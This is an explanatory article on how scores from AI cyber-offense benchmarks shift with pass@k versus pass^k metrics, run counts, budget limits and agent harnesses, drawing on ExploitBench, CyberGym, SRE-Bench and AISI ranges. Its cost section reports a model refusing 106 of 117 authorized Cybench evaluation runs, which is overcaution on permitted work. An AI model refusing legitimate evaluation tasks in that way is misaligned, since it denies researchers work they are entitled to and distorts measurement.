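Sol nearly always solved the protocols and file formats on the first attempt, so more attempts could add little. It never solved most of the games. The games also varied in difficulty, because if they had all been equally hard, Sol would have solved about 41% of them in four attempts, which is more than it did.

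Other models had similar pass@1 scores but gained different amounts from repeated attempts. With four attempts, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 rose from 53.9% to 61.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber rose from 56.8% to 72.5%. The gap between them grew from 2.9 to 10.7 percentage points.

GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2% at pass@4. A pass@4 score that high is almost no help in working out how difficulty varies across tasks, because the score would also have been nearly 100% if the tasks were all equally hard. The number of successes on each version is more informative.

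| Successes in four attempts | Versions (Astra) | Expected if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 191 | 157 |
| 3 | 33 | 86 |
| 2 | 23 | 18 |
| 1 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

Astra had more versions than expected at both ends of the table, so a minority were much harder for it than the rest. By the card method, a second attempt raises its score to about 95%, so most of the gain from repeated attempts comes early. It solved 191 of the 262 versions every time, which gives a pass^4 of 73%. The same 1,048 runs can therefore be reported as a score of 73%, 88% or 99%.

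Models with similar average scores can differ widely in reliability. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of accounting tasks, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had pass@1 scores of 29% and 28%. Gemini solved 18% of the tasks in all eight runs (its pass^8 score), while Kimi solved none that consistently. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the security of AI agents themselves, reports a fall from 72.2% at pass^1 to 59.6% at pass^5. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the score would have fallen to about 20%, so most of the successes were repeatable.

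### Solved once or solved usually

Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. That average includes the four unsolved scenarios, which count as zero. If Irregular weighted the scenarios equally, Sol succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at the other seven.

Irregular doesn't say how many attempts each scenario got. This matters for the 7 of 11, because a count of tasks solved at least once can rise but not fall as attempts are added. Another evaluator with the same model and twice as many attempts might well report 8 or 9. More attempts wouldn't systematically raise or lower the 28%.

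The two measures can even rank models differently. In July, Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's Atomic Challenges at least once. In the later test of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular found that Astra solved only 20 of the 22. But Astra had the higher average in all three subject areas:

| Area | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, same test |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 94% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 100% | 85% |
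| Evasion | 52% | 51% |

Astra never failed in the first two areas, so both of its unsolved challenges were in evasion (avoiding detection by security tools). Its evasion average was still as good as Sol's, so it probably did better than Sol on some of the other evasion challenges. Irregular doesn't give Sol's at-least-once count for the later test, so the counts of 22 and 20 come from separate tests, and part of the difference could be chance.

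Rankings also change with the metric in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Kimi K3 solved the most business tasks at least once in 20 runs (93.9%), but it solved only 17.6% in all 20 (pass^20). Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20.

### How ExploitBench combines its runs

ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 capabilities on each flaw, which adds another complication to its union score. Within a run, a model can submit as many programs as it likes, and it keeps the credit for any capability that one of them demonstrates, even if later programs don't. The headline score then pools the three runs, so a model could earn credit for reading memory in one run and for writing to it in another without doing both in the same run.

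For a single capability, such as code execution, the union is the same as pass@3. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, a pass@3 of 44%. Lee and Brumley also report that, on those 18 flaws, the median number of successful runs was two out of three. That median implies a single-run success rate between 24% and 36%, so the 44% would overstate what one run achieves.

The models were moderately consistent on the lower steps of the ladder. On flaws where at least one run built a primitive inside V8's sandbox (partial control over memory, still confined by the sandbox), about 60 to 80% of runs did so.

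The benchmark is much stricter within a single submission. The grader executes each submitted program three times, rearranging memory between executions, and gives credit for a primitive or for code execution only if the program succeeds all three times. So the exploits that count toward the score are reliable on the tested version of V8, even though the model may need several runs to produce one.

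OpenAI uses a different union for its own ExploitBench results. It counts the distinct capabilities demonstrated across five runs at each flaw, divides by 16, and averages over the 41 flaws. If two runs each demonstrate eight capabilities and share four of them, the union is 12 of 16, or 75%, although each run alone scored 50%. By September, OpenAI was reporting 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. If it kept the same rule, Astra demonstrated each capability at least once on each flaw, but the score doesn't show how often.

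Five runs give a model more chances to succeed than three, so OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable with Lee and Brumley's. Lee and Brumley faced the same problem in their own data, which had five runs per flaw for Anthropic's models and three for other developers' models. They used only three of the five Anthropic runs in the main comparison and kept the other two to check reliability.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra contains one more "best of". A note says that evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how long the model thinks. On SRE-Bench this choice hardly matters, since Sol's pass@1 climbs steadily from 5.8% at medium effort to 55.8% at the maximum. Where several settings score about the same, picking the highest will favour whichever one got lucky. (Some evaluators also pool the successes of different models, which raises separate questions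 about who did the work.)

### Whether anyone can use the later success

When a model fails three runs and succeeds in the fourth, the success is useful only if someone can tell it from the failures. In a capture-the-flag task, finding the flag shows that the run succeeded. ExploitBench's grader returns a list of the capabilities that each submission demonstrated.

SRE-Bench agents get no such reply. A private grader marks their answers after they submit them. Astra gave four answers for each of the 262 versions, and on 69 versions some were right and some were wrong. Picking one of the four at random would score 88.0% on average, the same as pass@1, while always picking a right answer when there was one would score 99.2%. Spence and colleagues didn't test any method of choosing, but they suggest a future test in which the agent must pick one of its four answers before the grader sees them.

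For Sol the same range runs from about 56% to 69%. Whether a real user ends up near the top or bottom of that range depends on the job. In SRE-Bench's malware tasks, the agent writes a tool that removes malicious software from a computer and leaves innocent files alone. A company with four such tools could try them on a copy of the infected machine, but might not notice if one left something behind. Pass@4 counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds, but a user who can't check the answers has no way to tell which attempt to use.

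A failed evasion attempt can alert the defender, so the average score across runs is more realistic than the share of challenges solved at least once. In July, Sol solved every evasion challenge at least once but averaged only 56%.

### How much ten runs can show

Long tests are expensive to repeat, so evaluators often publish results from ten runs or fewer. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that AISI ran two models ten times each on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack seven times and GPT-5.5 did so twice.

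A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate at least 95% of the time. The standard exact method for yes-or-no results gives these ranges:

| Model | Completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |

The ranges are very wide and they overlap, but overlap is only a rough guide, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Sol is probably better at this attack, but ten runs each are too few to tell by how much. With forty runs each and the same success rates, the ranges would narrow to 53–83% and 9–36% and no longer overlap.

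A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sol never completed AISI's other range, Doing Life, in ten attempts, but a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. Ten failures therefore leave considerable doubt for an evaluator who needs to rule out a dangerous ability.

Repeating a whole test also shows how much scores can vary. Irregular tested Sol on its Atomic Challenges in July and again for comparison with Astra. Sol's average score fell from 91% to 85% in vulnerability research, from 98% to 94% in network attacks, and from 56% to 51% in evasion. Irregular doesn't explain the changes, which could be due to chance or to differences in the set-up. Either way, a five-point difference between two models on this suite is weak evidence that one is better.

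### Variation between runs and between tasks

The intervals for The Last Ones cover only the variation between runs on the same network, so they don't show how Sol would do on a different one. Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten runs. It never completed Doing Life in ten attempts, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three of them. AISI judged the two ranges to be of similar difficulty overall, although Doing Life has some extra defences, such as antivirus software on every machine.

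Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two kinds of variation with a formula. If a benchmark's M tasks are a random sample from some wider population, and the model gets N runs at each, then:

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / M

The variance within a task is p(1 − p)/N, where p is the model's success rate on that task and N is the number of runs, so more runs shrink it. The variance between tasks stays the same however many runs the evaluator does, and only more tasks can reduce its effect.

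With one run per task, the scores on both imaginary benchmarks from earlier have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 16 percentage points. With ten runs per task, the standard error falls to 5 points on the benchmark where the model solves each task half the time. It stays at 16 on the benchmark of five certain successes and five certain failures, because the repeats always give the same answers. The evaluator knows exactly how the model does on those ten tasks, but the repeats add no information about how it would do on others.

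*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports a pass@1 of 46.3% for GPT-5.2, with an interval from 43.1% to 49.4%. It calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling tasks, keeping all 20 results for each task together. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would have given an interval of about one point either way, which is three times too narrow for a claim about business tasks in general.

Small task sets are the bigger danger in security testing, where a suite may have only ten or eleven scenarios. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* measured the effect by scoring Gemini 3.1 Pro on random subsets of its 119 chess positions, with three runs at each position. Pass@1 was 22.1% on the full set, but the middle 95% of scores on ten-position subsets ranged from 3.3% to 43.3%. Pass^3 was even less stable. It was 5.9% on the full set and zero on half of the ten-position subsets.

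The number of tasks can be misleading. SRE-Bench has 262 versions, but they come from 19 programs, and most programs appear in 16 versions. A model that understands one version of a program probably has the abilities it needs for the others. A score on the benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would do on an unfamiliar twentieth program than a score on 262 unrelated programs would be. Milletarì and Kundu warn that their simple model doesn't fit related or hand-picked tasks, and that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

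Their formula also helps an evaluator decide how to divide a fixed number of runs among tasks. With 300 runs, testing 300 tasks once each gives a more precise estimate of general ability than testing 30 tasks ten times each. But a single run per task can't distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves every task half the time. An evaluator who wants to report pass@k or pass^k has to test fewer tasks so that each can be run several times.

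## How limits on time, turns, tokens and money move a score

Besides choosing how many runs to do, an evaluator has to limit the time, turns, tokens or money each run can use. The limit affects the scores, and sometimes which model comes first.

### Four kinds of limit

Each kind of limit gives every model the same amount of one resource and lets the others vary.

| Limit | Equal for every model | Free to vary | At a disadvantage |
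|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes on the clock | Turns, tokens, money | Models that respond slowly |
| Turns | Rounds of output and tool use | Work done per turn, time, money | Models that work in many small steps |
| Tokens | Text read and written | Price, speed | Agents that carry a long memory |
| Money | Dollars spent | Turns, tokens, time | Expensive models |

Models can make very different numbers of calls in the same amount of time. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues report average numbers of model calls and average running times, which work out to 2.1 calls a minute for GLM-5.1 and 5.4 for GPT-5.5. At those rates, GLM-5.1 would make about 250 calls in the two hours allowed and GPT-5.5 about 645.

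Token use grows faster than the number of turns. A harness normally sends the model its whole memory at every turn, so the same text counts toward a token limit many times. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* estimates that on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns use about 16 million, or about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns. A token limit also counts all tokens equally, although tokens cost far more on some models than on others.

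In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested two DeepSeek models on Cybench with a limit on the money spent per run. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76.1% with a limit of $0.80, and the more expensive v4 Pro scored 43.9% with a limit of $0.75. Each tool call cost roughly ten times as much with Pro, so it averaged only 21 calls per run, compared with 96 for Flash. Pro's score is therefore weak evidence of what it could do with more money.

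How much work a model can do under a money limit depends partly on how the evaluator connects to it. Providers charge less for text they have just processed, and Lee and Brumley found that connecting to them directly, instead of through an intermediary that lost this discount, halved the cost of a run without changing the scores. Under a money limit, the same model would have done about twice as much work.

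### The case for counting turns

Lee and Brumley limit ExploitBench runs by turns instead of time, and their own timings support that decision. In runs that reached the faulty code, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 took less than three minutes on average to get there, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took almost four hours. Haiku averaged 32 turns and Gemini 144, which is still a wide gap but much narrower than the gap in time.

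They also point to ExploitGym, where the number of turns varied about eightfold between models under the same two-hour limit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the spread came from models giving up early. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average, 54 turns, because it often decided that a flaw couldn't be exploited and stopped. Its runs averaged 14 minutes. The number of turns per minute varied only about 2.6-fold between models.

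The best reply to Lee and Brumley is that a turn isn't a fixed amount of work. They define it as one round of thinking plus one tool call, but they also instruct the models to send several tool calls at once when the steps are independent. A model that does this can read five files in one turn instead of five. With the same limit of 300 turns, an average run cost $0.77 for MiniMax M2.7 and $203.93 for Claude Mythos Preview. A turn limit is a reasonable way to compare skill, but it can hide large differences in the resources used to get each score.

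Lee and Brumley argue that 300 turns are enough because failed runs didn't pile up at the limit. This is convincing for the weaker models but less so for Mythos Preview, which first gained control of memory outside V8's sandbox at turn 206 on average, with a standard deviation of 67 turns. Some of its runs must have got there close to the limit, and the average leaves out any run that would have needed more than 300 turns.

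OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further for security work, on the company's own implementation of ExploitBench. Sol did better and used its tokens more efficiently with a limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with a limit of 600.

Part of the gap at 300 turns came from the limit, but someone who saw only that result could easily conclude that the extra training had made the model worse at exploiting V8. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. The Cyber model tends to reason at greater length, so it may have needed longer to finish. Sol may also have had less room to improve.

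### From two hours to six

In ExploitGym's main test, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. Both models failed more than 80% of the tasks, so most of their failed runs ended before the two-hour limit. A longer limit might have helped in the runs that timed out.

The researchers raised the time limit to six hours for only two models, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, because testing more would have cost too much. Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and almost none after that. Mythos Preview gained quickly in the first hour, was still solving new tasks well after the second, and hadn't clearly levelled off by the sixth.

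The two-hour limit therefore understated what Mythos Preview could do but barely affected Opus 4.6's score. More time widened the gap between these two models, while more turns narrowed the gap between OpenAI's two, so a reader can't correct for a tight limit by adding the same amount to every score.

All the models together solved 190 different tasks in the two-hour test, and the six-hour runs brought the total to 239. Mythos Preview must have solved most of the 49 extra tasks, because Opus 4.6 solved so few. But the six-hour runs appear to have been fresh attempts, so some of those tasks may have needed only a second try rather than more time.

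### From 2.5 million tokens to 100 million

The most detailed evidence on token limits comes from AISI, which reported an experiment with Irregular in March 2026. They tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

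AISI's long runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run. AISI says the samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to give precise success rates.

The later paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, covers 71 capture-the-flag tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model got five runs per task, of up to 50 million tokens each. When the memory grew too long, the harness replaced older turns with a summary so the agent could continue. The researchers recorded how many tokens each successful run had used when it succeeded, so they could tell from one long run whether it would have succeeded under any smaller limit.

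The paper counts a model as still improving if its score is rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, and all ten models met that threshold at 50 million tokens. The threshold is low, equivalent to 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 355 runs per model, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to meet it. None of the curves had gone completely flat, but some may have been close.

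AISI gave five models up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, its simulated network attack. Three were still improving at that limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. No model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have resulted in zero complete attacks for every model.

The paper also reports that newer models solved more of the capture-the-flag tasks, solved them in a larger share of runs, and used fewer tokens on the ones they could solve. The first two gains were largest on hard tasks, where a small budget is most likely to run out.

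A bigger budget sometimes barely raises a score. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. Kassianik and colleagues tested agents on defensive work, using 31 questions from an exercise by the software company Splunk in which investigators search computer logs to reconstruct an attack. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers attribute the small gain to agents often spending the extra money on more searches after they have already missed the important clue.

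### Why AISI keeps a small limit for trends

AISI argues for large budgets but still uses 2.5 million tokens per task to measure how fast models are improving. It tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

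A trend in scores is easier to interpret if the limit stays the same for every model. If AISI had given each new model a larger budget than the last, part of the apparent progress would have come from the budget. AISI has results at 2.5 million tokens for models going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so readers can compare the newest models with much older ones.

The small limit also keeps some tasks hard enough that a model often fails them. AISI needs such tasks to find the point where the model's success rate drops to 80%. Without the limit, AISI says, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

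By spring 2026, the suite was too easy for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Six of its tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours, and the longest would take 12. Within the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five in every run, and solved the sixth in every run once the limit was removed. Because both models solved nearly everything, their scores can't separate them or show how much longer a task would have to be before they started to fail. AISI needs longer tasks, since a tighter limit would only measure how efficiently the models use tokens.

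The choice of limit also affects the trend. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the time horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, growth that is 60% faster would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. Both trends can be correct because they describe progress at different budgets.

The horizons are rougher estimates. AISI estimates that for the best models, the larger budget raises the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the fitted curve. The 2-hour figure looks low for a group that includes Mythos Preview, which has a perfect record on the longest tasks.

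### What a success costs

Cost per run can mislead because it leaves out how often runs succeed. Wang and colleagues report six models' average cost per run in ExploitGym. Multiplying a model's average by the 898 tasks and dividing by the number it solved gives its cost per success.

| Model | Average cost per run | Tasks solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | 120 | $259 |
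| GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | 54 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.40 | 7 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9.02 | 12 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | 15 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $6.39 | 4 | $1,435 |

GPT-5.5 had the most expensive runs but the lowest cost per success. Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but it stopped so early that each success cost a third as much. The figures for models with few successes could change a lot if someone repeated the test.

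Cost per success also differs from the average cost of a successful run, which was $22.99 for GPT-5.5. That figure is lower because it leaves out the money spent on failed runs, which an attacker or a security team also has to pay for.

Kassianik and colleagues report the cost per solved task on a 39-task version of Cybench. They ran each model three times on each task and stopped any run that exceeded its spending limit. The table shows some of their results.

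| Model | Limit per run | Success rate | Runs refused | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, re-scored | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears cheapest only because it refused most of the tasks, and a refusal costs almost nothing. A low cost per success means little when the success rate is also very low. Sol scored 87.2% in a new test after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though other things may have changed between the two tests.

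The published cost per solved task appears to be the total cost of all three runs per task divided by the number of tasks solved in an average run. The totals for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Pro are higher than 39 runs could have cost under their limits, so they must cover all 117 runs. Dividing by the number of successful runs instead, as Irregular proposes, gives about $0.39 for GPT-5.5, a third of the published figure. The order of the models stays the same, but a comparison with another group's results could be wrong by a factor of three.

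For the re-scored row, Kassianik and colleagues applied a smaller budget to finished runs, counting a run as failed if it had spent more than $0.80 before succeeding. GPT-5.5's score fell by 2.6 points and Opus 4.8's by 18.8, which widened GPT-5.5's lead from about 20 points to 36.

For DeepSeek v4 Flash, the higher limit added $18.45 to the total cost and the equivalent of four solved tasks, or about $4.60 per extra task. Under the lower limit, the average cost per solved task was $1.03. The average can therefore remain low even when additional successes are expensive.

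### Three cheap runs or one expensive run

Comparing two models at equal spending is harder than dividing one price by the other. In an invented example, a cheap model costs $10 per run and succeeds 30% of the time, while an expensive one costs $30 per run and succeeds 60% of the time.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $10 | $30 |
| Success rate of a single run | 30% | 60% |
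| Runs for $30 | 3 | 1 |
| Tasks solved when spending $30 on each | 30% to 66% | 60% |
| Cost per success | $33 | $50 |

On single runs, the expensive model solves twice as many tasks as the cheap one. With $30 to spend on each task, the cheap model could do slightly better than the expensive one or much worse. It solves 66% of tasks if they are all equally hard for it and its failures are random, but only 30% if it solves the same tasks every time. Its cost per success is $33 in both cases. In the second case, someone who needs to break into one particular system or check one particular program could keep paying for cheap runs and never succeed.

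On ExploitBench, several cheap runs did worse than one expensive run. Three GPT-5.5 runs cost about $154 per flaw, three quarters of the price of one Mythos Preview run. In Lee and Brumley's main test, those three runs didn't achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview achieved it in at least 24% of its single runs. A fourth GPT-5.5 run would have made the spending equal but probably wouldn't have changed the result much.

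*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares one long run with the best of ten runs a tenth as long by the same model, so both use the same total number of tokens. It covers five benchmarks outside security. At the largest budgets, using the best of ten short runs raised the average score from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

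At smaller budgets, the single long run often scored higher. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten short runs did better only once the total budget reached somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens, because each short run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long one. Hacking tasks are probably more like the command-line and programming tasks than the medical questions, since the agent has to build on its earlier steps, but the paper didn't test this.

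### Reading a curve of success against budget

A curve of score against budget lets readers find the score at the budget they care about and see whether a higher limit would probably have raised the score. A company with $5 to spend on each program and a government worried about a rich attacker can use the same curve.

The full curve can also show where one model falls behind another. On The Last Ones, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens, on average, than any other model. A test with a small budget could have ended before GLM-5.2 stalled and ranked the two models as equals.

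Many reports don't even state the limit they used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* checked 61 published sources for its five benchmarks outside security. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit, and 57 gave no turn limit. Some evaluators may not have set such limits, but readers can't tell which.

A curve of score against tokens doesn't show price or speed, so two models with identical curves could differ tenfold in cost. A curve of average success also doesn't show whether a model solves the same tasks every time or different ones. Most of these curves count everything solved so far, so they never fall, even if a model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This matters when the task is to write a report on a flaw, though hardly at all when it is to capture a flag.

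The low-budget end of a curve can also mislead, because researchers usually take those results from the early part of long runs. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, the agents weren't told their spending limits. An agent told it had only $0.80 might skip slow preparation and try its best idea first.

A flat stretch in a curve of score against time is easy to misread, because the model may have stopped early. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, so its curve would be nearly flat long before the two-hour limit. More time alone wouldn't have helped, but a harness that prompted the model to keep going might have.

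## What the surrounding software and additional models contribute

When a combined system beats a single model, the improvement could come from its models, the software around them or the number of attempts. Most comparisons between the two change several of these at once, though a few published tests change only one.

### GPT-5.5 in three set-ups

Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench's 41 flaws in their own plain harness, in the same harness with automatic reminders, and in OpenAI's Codex. For each flaw, the table counts anything achieved in at least one of three runs. Engine-level primitives are those still confined by V8's sandbox.

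| GPT-5.5 | Plain harness | With reminders | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws triggered | 27 | 32 | 31 |
| Flaws with an engine-level primitive | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| Flaws with a primitive outside the sandbox | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flaws with code execution | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average cost per run | $51 | $67 | $10 |
| Total cost per flaw with an engine-level primitive | about $490 | about $370 | about $60 |

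The reminders and Codex helped a lot in the middle of the ladder but made almost no difference at the top, where a change of one flaw could easily be due to chance. Some of the gain from reminders may come from extra work, since those runs cost 30% more. Extra spending can't explain the gain from Codex, which cost a fifth as much as the plain harness. Lee and Brumley attribute the higher score to Codex's instructions and memory management, and the time savings to runs ending early, but they didn't test these features separately.

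GPT-5.5 was the only model tested in its vendor's own tool, so the result is weak evidence about how Claude Code would affect Claude's performance or how Gemini CLI would affect Gemini's. The reminders were tested on all nine models.

| Model | Flaws with an engine-level primitive, plain → reminders | Cost per run, plain → reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | $204 → $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | $51 → $67 |
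| Kimi K2.6 | 0 → 3 | $5 → $7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | $30 → $46 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3 → 3 | $6 → $7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 → 0 | $0.81 → $2.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0 → 0 | $0.77 → $1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 | $35 → $53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | $28 → $20 |

With reminders, Opus 4.7 cost about 55% more but didn't build primitives on any more flaws. Mythos Preview went from 21 to 27 flaws on which it got past the sandbox, but from 18 to 16 on which it achieved code execution. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The two large ones are GPT-5.5's rise and Gemini's fall.

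Failed connections to Google's service are another possible cause of Gemini's fall. Its coached runs had about three times as many of these failures, which ended runs early. That would explain why Gemini was the only model whose runs became cheaper. Gemini also reached the faulty code on only 29 flaws, down from 40, and lost connections would explain that drop more easily than unhelpful reminders would. Lee and Brumley conclude that developers can't swap one model for another and leave the coaching unchanged. The different results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 support that conclusion, but the evidence that reminders harm Gemini is weak.

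### The same models in different coding tools

Wiz tested more combinations. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* explains that the company runs many models in several coding tools to separate the effect of the tool from that of the model. These are some of its overall scores, all based on the best of three runs:

| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 26.2% | 36.8% |
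| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 47.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21 points higher than Opus 4.6 in Gemini CLI but 21 points lower in OpenCode, an open-source tool. Two evaluators, one using only Gemini CLI and the other only OpenCode, would therefore disagree about which model is better. All three models did best in their own vendor's tool (GPT-5.2 scored 24.3% in Codex).

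Ten models ran in all three harnesses in the table. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 10 to 32 points, while the gap between the best and worst models in a single harness was 27 to 40 points. The harness therefore mattered nearly as much as the model. On ExploitBench it mattered much less, at least for code execution, because eight of the nine models almost never achieved it in any set-up.

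The harness can also change how much work a model does. Opus 4.6 ran for an average of 8.2 minutes in Claude Code and 3.7 minutes in Gemini CLI, so the longer runs may explain part of the 21-point difference between the two harnesses. The harness's effect depends on the task. According to Wiz, moving Opus 4.6 from Claude Code to Gemini CLI cut its score from 49.4% to 12.3% on finding flaws in source code, but only from 41.9% to 38.7% on web hacking.

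### Combined systems on CyberGym

Most makers of combined systems publish a CyberGym score. Single models' scores on this benchmark rose from 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a figure given by depthfirst, to 83.1% for Mythos Preview ten months later. *CyberGym Benchmark*, a wiki page, lists 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and credits the figure to Anthropic.

 

These gains are hard to reconcile with TrendAI's estimate that a better model adds a few points and a better system adds 50. Software accounts for part of the rise, since Anthropic credited some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement to a better harness. But most of the makers' claims about their systems rest on score gaps much smaller than the 65 points between Sonnet 4 and Mythos Preview.

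MDASH scored 88.45% in May 2026, about five points above Mythos Preview. The two systems used different models, so the gap doesn't measure what the harness adds, although the wiki treats it that way. MDASH's result came from generally available models, and Mythos Preview wasn't one. To show how much the harness adds, Microsoft would have to publish the score of MDASH's best model working alone. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Beats Anthropic and OpenAI on Key Cybersecurity Test* gives 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but Microsoft didn't say whether MDASH used that model.

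Later MDASH scores vary by more than MDASH's lead over Mythos Preview. Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* reported 96.55% in June. In August, Microsoft AI gave three figures: 96% if any crash counts, 90.4% if at least one of several inputs triggers the intended flaw, and 86.3% if the system has to choose a single input. Microsoft AI also says that combining its own small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, with GPT-5.4 costs half as much as the previous best combination. The small model can handle up to 90% of the work. In this case, the additional model seems mainly to have lowered costs.

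AESIR scored 97%, 30 points more than its main model, Opus 4.6, but the gap doesn't measure what the software added to Opus. TrendAI reports that Opus handled only about 31% of the solved tasks. Conventional tools solved another 30% without any language model, which leaves about 39% for the other six models. Opus could probably have solved many of the tasks that AESIR gave to cheaper tools or models.

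AESIR's memory of earlier tasks also matters, because CyberGym has about eight tasks per software project and a success on one can help with several others. TrendAI says the system couldn't see the fixed program while it worked, but every success or failure updated its stored knowledge. If those results came from the benchmark's grader, later rounds of development benefited from its feedback. TrendAI doesn't say whether the 97% comes from one final pass or combines successes from all 60 rounds.

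The reported cost is also puzzling. TrendAI puts the total at around $6,000 in model fees and says an AI attempt at a task that simpler tools could have solved costs $6. At that price, the total would pay for about one attempt at each of the roughly 1,020 tasks that AESIR solved with a model, with nothing left for failed attempts. Either most attempts cost much less than $6 or the total leaves out some costs.

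Tencent (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because both systems used the same model, GLM-5.1. Tencent's system, Xuanwu Atuin AI, scored 84.0%, while the model's developer, Zhipu AI, reported 68.7% using Claude Code. The model therefore doesn't explain the 15-point gap. But different companies ran the tests, and Tencent doesn't compare their spending.

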